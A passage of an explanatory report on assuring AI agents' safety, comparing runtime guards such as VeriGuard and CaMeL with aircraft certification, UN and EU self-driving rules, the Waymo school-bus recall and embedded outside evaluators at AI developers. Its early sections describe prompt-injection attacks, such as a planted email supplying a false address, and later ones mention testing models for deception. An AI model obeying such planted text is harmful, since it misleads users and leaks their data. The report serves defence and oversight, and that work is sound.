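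The tests used simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Completion probably rose partly because the agent can try again after a blocked call. However, the researchers count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so better compliance alone can raise the completion figure.

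Agent-C models the company's own records. The tools' developers write small queries that look up, for example, who placed an order or how they paid. These records are much easier to describe than the open internet, but they can still be misleading. In one of the paper's rules, the agent identifies a customer by looking up an email address, so anyone who knows the address can pass the check.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a safety request into a short program and a formal statement of what the program must do. A verification tool then proves that the program does what the statement requires. At run time, the program allows or blocks each of the agent's actions.

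The proof covers the program but not its inputs. A language model reads the agent's records and fills in values such as the recipients of an email. If it misses a recipient, the verified program makes a decision that is correct for the incomplete list but may be wrong for the actual email. A language model also writes the formal statement, so the user still has to check that the statement matches the original request.

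Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against four kinds of attack, including prompt injection, in ten settings such as finance and commerce. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the result depended heavily on what happened after an alarm:

| Response to an alarm | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
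| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent to plan again | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Tell the agent and block the call | 0% | 63.3% |

Ending the task is the closest equivalent to stopping a car, and it made the agent useless under attack. The last option did slightly better than the unguarded agent did with no attack (61.7%). With Claude Sonnet 4, the same protection slightly reduced the share of tasks completed, from 89.0% to 85.1%.

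The proof probably contributed little to the zero attack success rates. A language model that judged each action without a proof also stopped every attack, but with it the Gemini agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so the result gives little evidence of how VeriGuard would perform against attackers who know how it works and target the model that fills in the values.

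### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. In this system, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot call tools. The software that runs the plan tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before each tool call, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

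An agent arranging the family trip from the first section might receive an email, apparently from the visa office, asking for a passport scan. The email cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never received it. But if the plan already includes sending a scan to the visa office, the email could still supply a false address. The check can block sending the scan to any address that came from an email, or require the user's approval first.

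*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which only limits the services a program can reach. If the sandbox permits email, an attacker can still get the agent to send private data in a plausible message. The paper also criticizes CaMeL for writing plans in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible data types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

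CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some of this gap is inherent in the design, because a request such as "do whatever my landlord's email asks" gives the first model too little information to write a plan.

CaMeL models where data come from and who may receive them. It makes no assumption about what a stranger's message contains, so it over-approximates the text an agent might read. It therefore does not need to assume that no message contains planted instructions, the assumption that makes contracts for agents so hard to defend. But it does not ensure that the information is true. If a web page gives a false price for a hotel, the agent will still follow its plan and book the room.

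### Stopping halfway through a task

All these guards sometimes have to stop an agent partway through a task. The blade stays still once the light curtain's machine stops, but payments and messages that an agent has already sent still take effect after the agent stops.

Suppose an agent sends a hotel €1,500 and receives an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error does not prove that nothing happened. The payment may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it stops, the guest may have no room. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank can recognise and ignore repeats. The bank has to provide this, because the agent's own log cannot make the bank reject duplicates. If the bank does not, the safest course is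 usually to check the account before doing anything else.

A data migration is easier within one database, because the database can group the changes into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or changes nothing. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this to an agent's entire task. The task counts as finished only if it meets its conditions and breaks no rules. Otherwise, the system reverses its effects or compensates for them.

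If the data move between two companies, neither database can reverse the changes in both. Engineers then use a saga, which divides the work into steps and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first, in that order. Engineers can also copy all the records, check them, and delete the originals last. An agent that stops before the deletion leaves the old system working, though the copies go out of date if customers keep using that system.

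An agent cannot roll back a correspondence, because deleting the record of a message does not retract it. The agent can only compensate by sending another message. Stopping can also do harm. If an agent stops after accepting a supplier's offer but before telling its user, the supplier may start work on an order that the user knows nothing about.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some existing mechanisms leave recovery to the model that may have caused the problem. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, either of which the model might invent. RAC instead works from a log of what the agent did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026)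 points out that recovery is even harder when several agents act at once, because undoing one agent's work may disturb another's.

Designers also disagree about whether a compensating action needs its own authorisation. In the *Five-Plane* design, permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it if the conditions for that permission no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation. The first approach is faster but could repeat Cruise's mistake, for example by cancelling a booking that had actually succeeded. The second could repeat Waymo's if an outage at a payment company left thousands of agents waiting for approval at once. Automatic compensation seems reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and the agent can confirm what happened. Otherwise, separate approval seems reasonable.

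Agents can also avoid some of these problems by doing the reversible steps first. For the family trip, the agent could reserve a hotel with free cancellation, ask the travellers to approve the whole plan, and only then buy the non-refundable flights. Until it buys the flights, the agent can fall back on cancelling the hotel, as the cart falls back on braking. The guard therefore has to stop the agent early enough for the cancellation to go through before the free cancellation period ends.

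## Certification of aircraft and automated vehicles

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a government authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, that the design is safe. In Europe, an authority also has to approve the design of an automated car before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own cars comply with safety standards, and the regulator steps in if the cars turn out to be dangerous.

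### Severity classes for aircraft failures

Aircraft engineers list the ways in which each function could fail, such as every cockpit display going blank. They classify each failure by its effect, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Class | Typical effect | Most often it may happen, per flight hour | Software level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
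| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from the accident record. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 100 such possible failures could therefore be lost once in ten million hours and still comply.

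In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is, so engineers duplicate critical parts. As with the sensors in RSS, duplication works only if the copies fail independently.

### Why software gets objectives instead of a failure rate

Adding a second computer does not protect against software mistakes if both run the same program. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost both of its navigation computers within a tenth of a second, because a number that depended on the rocket's sideways speed became too large for the code they shared. The code came from Ariane 4, which never built up as much sideways speed so early in its flight.

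Software also does not wear out, so engineers cannot measure its failure rate on a test bench as they can a pump's. It fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and how often that happens depends on its environment. Testing cannot establish a rate as low as one in a billion either, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave.

Regulators therefore accept evidence about how carefully the software was written and checked. The usual standard, DO-178C, published in 2011, sets the objectives in the table. They cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and control of changes. At level A, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives. The authority's reviewers typically examine samples of the work at four stages, from the first plans to the finished product.

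The levels differ most in how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. Level A requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself, and four are enough:

| Low? | Wheels up? | Flaps up? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
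| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

At level B, the warning only has to sound in one test and stay silent in another, so the engineers could run one test with all three conditions true and another with all three false. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between wheels and flaps, both tests would still pass, but the test in the first row of the table would fail. Level C requires only that every statement in the program run at least once. A supplement to the standard, DO-333, lets engineers use formal proofs in place of some tests.

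Nobody has shown that meeting the 71 objectives produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. Meeting them is good evidence that the code does what its requirements say, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right for real-world conditions. The Boeing 737 MAX had a fault in its requirements.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

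Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" on the assumption that the crew would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the control column, and switch off the stabiliser's motor if the movement continued. Boeing's engineers had observed a typical reaction time of about four seconds in a simulator, and had also found that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

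On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The day before, another crew had the same failure on the same aircraft and landed safely with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure. Its crew did switch off the stabiliser's motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel. The two crashes killed 346 people.

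The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser but had not reproduced the sensor fault that caused the movement. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also triggered shaking of the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose several apparent problems at once. The tests had confirmed Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond, but under easier conditions than those in the real flights.

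The class mattered because a single fault is allowed to cause a "major" failure, so one sensor was acceptable. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, which meets the target for "major". If one crew in ten then loses control, the aircraft crashes once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could lose control, but two of the three crews known to have faced the failure did.

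Outside review did not correct the mistake. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time, from about 0.6° to 2.5°. FAA certification engineers later told government auditors that they had not known about the change.

Monitoring after approval was also too slow. After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In December 2018, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened three months after that estimate.

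The 737 MAX began returning to service in the United States in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. The aircraft's safety therefore depends much less on how quickly the crew diagnoses a malfunction.

### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

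A neural network could meet the coverage rules of DO-178C almost automatically. Its program repeatedly multiplies numbers by stored weights and adds the results, so a few inputs can run every line. The network's behavior depends on the weights, which come from training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A camera system that fails to detect runways at sunset could therefore still meet those rules.

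EASA's solution is "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data and the training. The developer first states the operational design domain of the learned component and shows that the training data cover it and have correct labels. The developer then tests the network on data not used in training, to see how well it handles new cases. These tests have to be repeated after the network is converted to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its output.

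This brings the environment model into the certification evidence, though Ryan and McDermid's objection about unlisted features such as murals still applies.

EASA has introduced this guidance in stages. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) describes a first roadmap in February 2020, guidance in December 2021 for level 1 systems, which assist people, and a draft in February 2023 that added level 2, in which people and machines work as a team. For 2028, EASA planned guidance for level 3, which needs no human intervention. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

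The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, since 2019. It was still a draft when EASA made that proposal. The early work concentrates on networks whose weights stay fixed after approval, because continued learning in service would invalidate the test results.

### How a safety case works

DO-178C specifies which evidence a developer should produce. Engineers have not agreed on such a list for automated driving, so the new rules for cars require a safety case. In a safety case, the manufacturer makes claims, chooses the evidence for each one, and argues that the evidence is sufficient to support it.

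The imaginary robotaxi described earlier could not always stop within the 40 m it could see on a wet downhill street. Part of its safety case might look like this:

- **Main claim**: the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
- **Supporting claim**: it can always stop within the distance it can see.
- **Argument**: on a wet 8% slope with 40 m of visibility, the software limits the speed to 43 km/h, from which the car stops in about 38 m.
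- **Evidence**: brake tests on wet slopes, and tests showing that the software applies the limit.
- **Assumptions**: the car can brake at 3 m/s² on any wet, level road, and it can tell that the road is wet.

A written assumption about braking can prompt an assessor to ask about wet leaves, on which the car might brake at only 2 m/s². The manufacturer then has to supply evidence about braking on leaves, lower the limit or exclude leaf-covered streets.

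Safety cases became common in the British offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. They have also failed badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had treated it as paperwork, assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and missed the fire hazard.

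The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. An assessor who only checks whether the document is complete will not correct this bias. The assessor has to look for false assumptions and missing hazards, which takes expertise and access to the company's data.

### The UN rules of 24 June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for cars that drive themselves. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries voted on the same rules twice, once under each of two older international agreements. The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that require a person to take over at the limits of that domain.

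*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the central part of the draft that preceded the vote. The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain, identify the hazards and show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Authorities judge whether each test environment, including the simulators, is credible, and can demand demonstrations or more tests.

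The assessment also covers the company's organisation. The company needs a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities covering the car from its design to its time on the road, and independent auditors must audit the system periodically. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* says approval will examine a manufacturer's safety culture as well as its vehicles. As under DO-178C, the authority relies partly on the quality of the process because it cannot measure the product's failure rate directly.

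After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate incidents, report the relevant ones to the authorities and update its list of hazards. Each car must record safety-related data in a standard format so investigators can retrieve it.

The draft contained few numbers. It required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which, like RSS, allows for crashes that somebody else causes. According to the forum's session reports, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. Much will therefore depend on the accompanying guidance, which was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules.

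Fixed tests would make approvals easier to compare, but a manufacturer could tune its software to pass them, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. A safety case is harder to game this way, though two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same evidence.

### The binding regulation and the global template

The two votes have different legal effects. The UN regulation falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries, Japan and the United Kingdom. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. If the German authority approves an automated driving system, for example, the manufacturer does not need a second approval for it in Japan.

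This regulation is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), members have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, which means at least 13 of the 62. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026) explains that the regulation is a template. Each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law, and countries do not have to recognise one another's decisions. China has said that its national rules will build on the template and add more detailed requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into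 its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators accept as good evidence.

### The competent and careful driver

Under the UN rules, an automated car must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 injury crashes a year, and these impaired or distracted drivers cause 40 of them while covering very little of the distance. An automated fleet that drove the same total distance would match the average driver if it caused 100 crashes, but it could cause no more than about 60 to match careful drivers.

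The safety of careful drivers is harder to measure than that of drivers in general, because crash statistics do not separate the two. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would let manufacturers use a model of a reference driver, rules of good behaviour or both. They would have to explain their choice and allow for national differences. The proposal does not rank these methods.

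An older UN regulation for automated lane keeping, No. 157, gives an example of a reference driver. In its guidance for cut-ins, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the danger and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to about 7.6 m/s². If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, this driver needs about 21 m to avoid a collision. At that closing speed, an automated car that crashes when the gap was 25 m does worse than the reference driver, while a crash from a 15 m gap counts as unavoidable.

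A car with the same brakes that started braking after half a second would need only 14.5 m, so this standard can excuse crashes that a machine could avoid. It also works best for situations that a few numbers can describe, such as cut-ins. How a careful driver would respond to a crowd leaving a stadium is much more a matter of opinion.

### The European Union's regulation

The EU had its own rules before the UN vote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally covered three uses of fully automated vehicles: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking in predefined car parks. The regulation has since changed, most recently in March 2026.

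The 2022 text requires evidence for three kinds of scenario. *Nominal* scenarios are ordinary, foreseeable situations, *critical* ones include rare events and conditions such as low sun shining into the cameras, and *failure* scenarios involve broken components. As under the UN rules, the manufacturer must also have a safety management system and report data from cars in use. After the technology is approved, member states can still regulate the cars' circulation, including where they may drive.

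The text defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than for "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. For a robotaxi, the natural comparison is therefore with human-driven taxis in the same area. Their performance is easier to measure than that of a competent and careful driver, but it is probably a less demanding standard because real taxi drivers are sometimes careless.

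### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. None of these standards covers the safety of automated driving itself. If the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) suspects a dangerous defect, it can investigate and, if necessary, order a recall. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it kept Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways.

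Here is how the four sets of rules compare:

| | UN regulation | UN template | EU regulation of 2022 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, where countries apply it | Only if a country adopts it | Yes, in all member states | No standard specific to automated driving |
| Who decides before sale? | An approval authority | Depends on the country | An approval authority | The manufacturer |
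| Standard | Competent and careful driver | Competent and careful driver | Comparable manual driving | Existing vehicle standards and no unreasonable safety defect |
| After sale | Monitoring and reports | Monitoring and reports | Monitoring and reports | Crash reports, investigation and recall |

Self-certification lets companies release and improve software quickly, and Waymo's record suggests that the resulting vehicles can be much safer overall than human drivers. However, no federal authority has to examine a new version of the software before companies use it on public roads, so outsiders may learn of a fault only from its effects.

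### The Waymo school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop and then drive on too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move.

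Neither part was obviously dangerous alone. Making way for a bus is usually good driving, and better predictions should make a car safer. The fault appeared only when the new predictions were combined with the old feature in front of a stopped school bus, so checking only the changed component could easily have missed it.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report about a car in Atlanta that had driven around a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that earlier cases were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

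Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, so the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release and the end of the repair. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would stop driving at times when children were travelling, as the district had requested. Like California's freeway ban, this restriction would depend on a condition that a car can easily check, in this case the time.

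One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. As with the 737 MAX, safety depended on a correct human response that did not come. The software update could not have prevented this mistake unless it also stopped the car from relying on the assistant's answer.

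Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. The Waymo drove normally by the standard of the surrounding traffic, but a competent and careful driver would have waited. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and the company said that its updated cars did better than people. The recall report does not give the number of stopped buses the cars had met, which an outsider would need to check this claim.

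NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations came after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later violations. The original fault may be gone, while other faults or other wrong answers from remote staff cause the same kind of violation.

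The American system found the problem within weeks but took almost a year after the fix to open a formal inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Under the UN rules, an approval authority could have audited Waymo's update testing before the August release. That might have helped, but only if the auditors had asked about stopped school buses or about changes that affect several features at once. Waymo had validated its fix before installing it, so those tests probably also lacked some of the situations in which the cars later failed.

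Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that time, and a citation requires a record of the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, but in a city whose buses have none, the same behaviour could continue without being counted.

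## Approval and outside assessment of AI agents

As of late 2026, developers can release AI agents without approval from any authority in the United States and, for most uses, in the European Union. An agent inside a medical device still needs whatever approval the device needs. Some parts of type approval exist for agents, but they come from an EU law, voluntary promises, and contracts between developers and the evaluators they invite.

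| | Automated car under the UN rules | AI agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared use | Operational design domain | Intended purpose under the EU's AI Act; elsewhere, whatever the developer's terms allow |
| Safety argument | Compulsory safety case | Some developers publish risk reports or safety cases, mostly about models rather than products |
| Independent assessor | An authority that can demand evidence and refuse approval | Evaluators who can publish findings but cannot stop a release |
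| Control of changes | The authority decides whether a change needs new approval | The developer decides, except after substantial changes to high-risk systems in the EU |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory | Compulsory for developers of the most powerful models in the EU and California |
| Power to withdraw | The authority can withdraw approval | The European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model; the United States has no approval to withdraw |

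### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act ties many of its duties to a system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions its provider specifies. This resembles an operational design domain. A system usually counts as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Its provider must manage the risks, document the design, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents. For most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own system and can sell it without outside approval.

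The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, while one sold for booking hotels is not. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its user chooses the task. If an employer turns one into a tool for ranking applicants, it can take on the provider's duties because it changed the agent's purpose. The employer knows how it uses the agent but probably knows little about the underlying model.

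General-purpose models have their own rules, which apply whatever people use them for. Developers must give technical information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses on its list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting technical standards were late.

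### Standards for agents

The American standards institute NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work includes security and identity, such as how a website can tell which agent is contacting it and on whose authority. Such identity checks would help with one condition in the travel agent's domain described earlier, that the account holder gave the instruction, but they would not show that the agent carries it out safely.

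ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Like an audit of a car manufacturer's safety management system, a certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not that any particular agent is safe. The standard does not yet have an equivalent of the 71 objectives that aircraft software must meet.

Standards for the evaluators are just as new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standard yet settles what information evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work.

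### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

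METR has used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

A second report published the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

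Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning that depends on it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. An approval authority faces less of this problem because it can refuse approval until it has seen the evidence, and it doesn't have to publish any of it.

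### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations on 16 November. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The detailed terms differ between organisations.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can see a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning and records of earlier tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to provide and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI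 Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

Six people from Apollo Research are working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need a log or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

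OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider the programme far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of credible evaluators for work that OpenAI allowed voluntarily.

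Another weakness is that AI developers may pay their own assessors. Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for the pilot. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Car manufacturers also pay for their approval tests, but a public authority makes the approval decision.

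### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published at the end of November 2026. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

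This would add a legal right to enter and an authority able to stop the work, both of which today's evaluators lack. It would also allow intervention earlier than type approval does, since training can be blocked before there is a product to approve. But the proposals concern models and the companies that train them. A travel company that connects an approved model to its customers' bank accounts could still create a danger that the model's evaluators never examined.

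### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream from downstream safety work. Upstream work assesses what a general model can do, such as help someone make a weapon, and downstream work assesses what harm a product can cause where people use it. The paper's example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the main protection might be a limit on how hard the robot can push a frail resident. In a factory, the main protection might instead be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

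They think model developers and downstream engineers can learn from each other. Developers' knowledge of a model's limits could inform the safety analysis of a ship that uses the model to plan its voyages. Downstream engineers have long experience with safeguards that fail together, which could help developers judge whether several filters on a model protect better than one.

McDermid and colleagues also examine a Google DeepMind framework in which one level of protection requires a safety case showing that incidents stay below a set number. For a harm as severe as a biological attack, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard is triggered, even if no harm follows. With several safeguards in place, developers could set a target above zero and learn from incidents before every safeguard had failed. This works only for attempts that trigger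 at least one safeguard.

### What is missing from frontier safety cases

Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote a more critical paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In it, Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general models) concentrate on the moment of release. The typical argument is that the developer tested the finished model and found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing an engine against bird strikes, for instance, is only one step in the safety argument.

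They want the safety case to start before training and continue until the model is retired. It would cover choices such as whether to leave weapons-related material out of the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Otherwise, they warn, safety cases can become "paper safety", which confirms a decision already made. The Nimrod's safety case failed in much this way.

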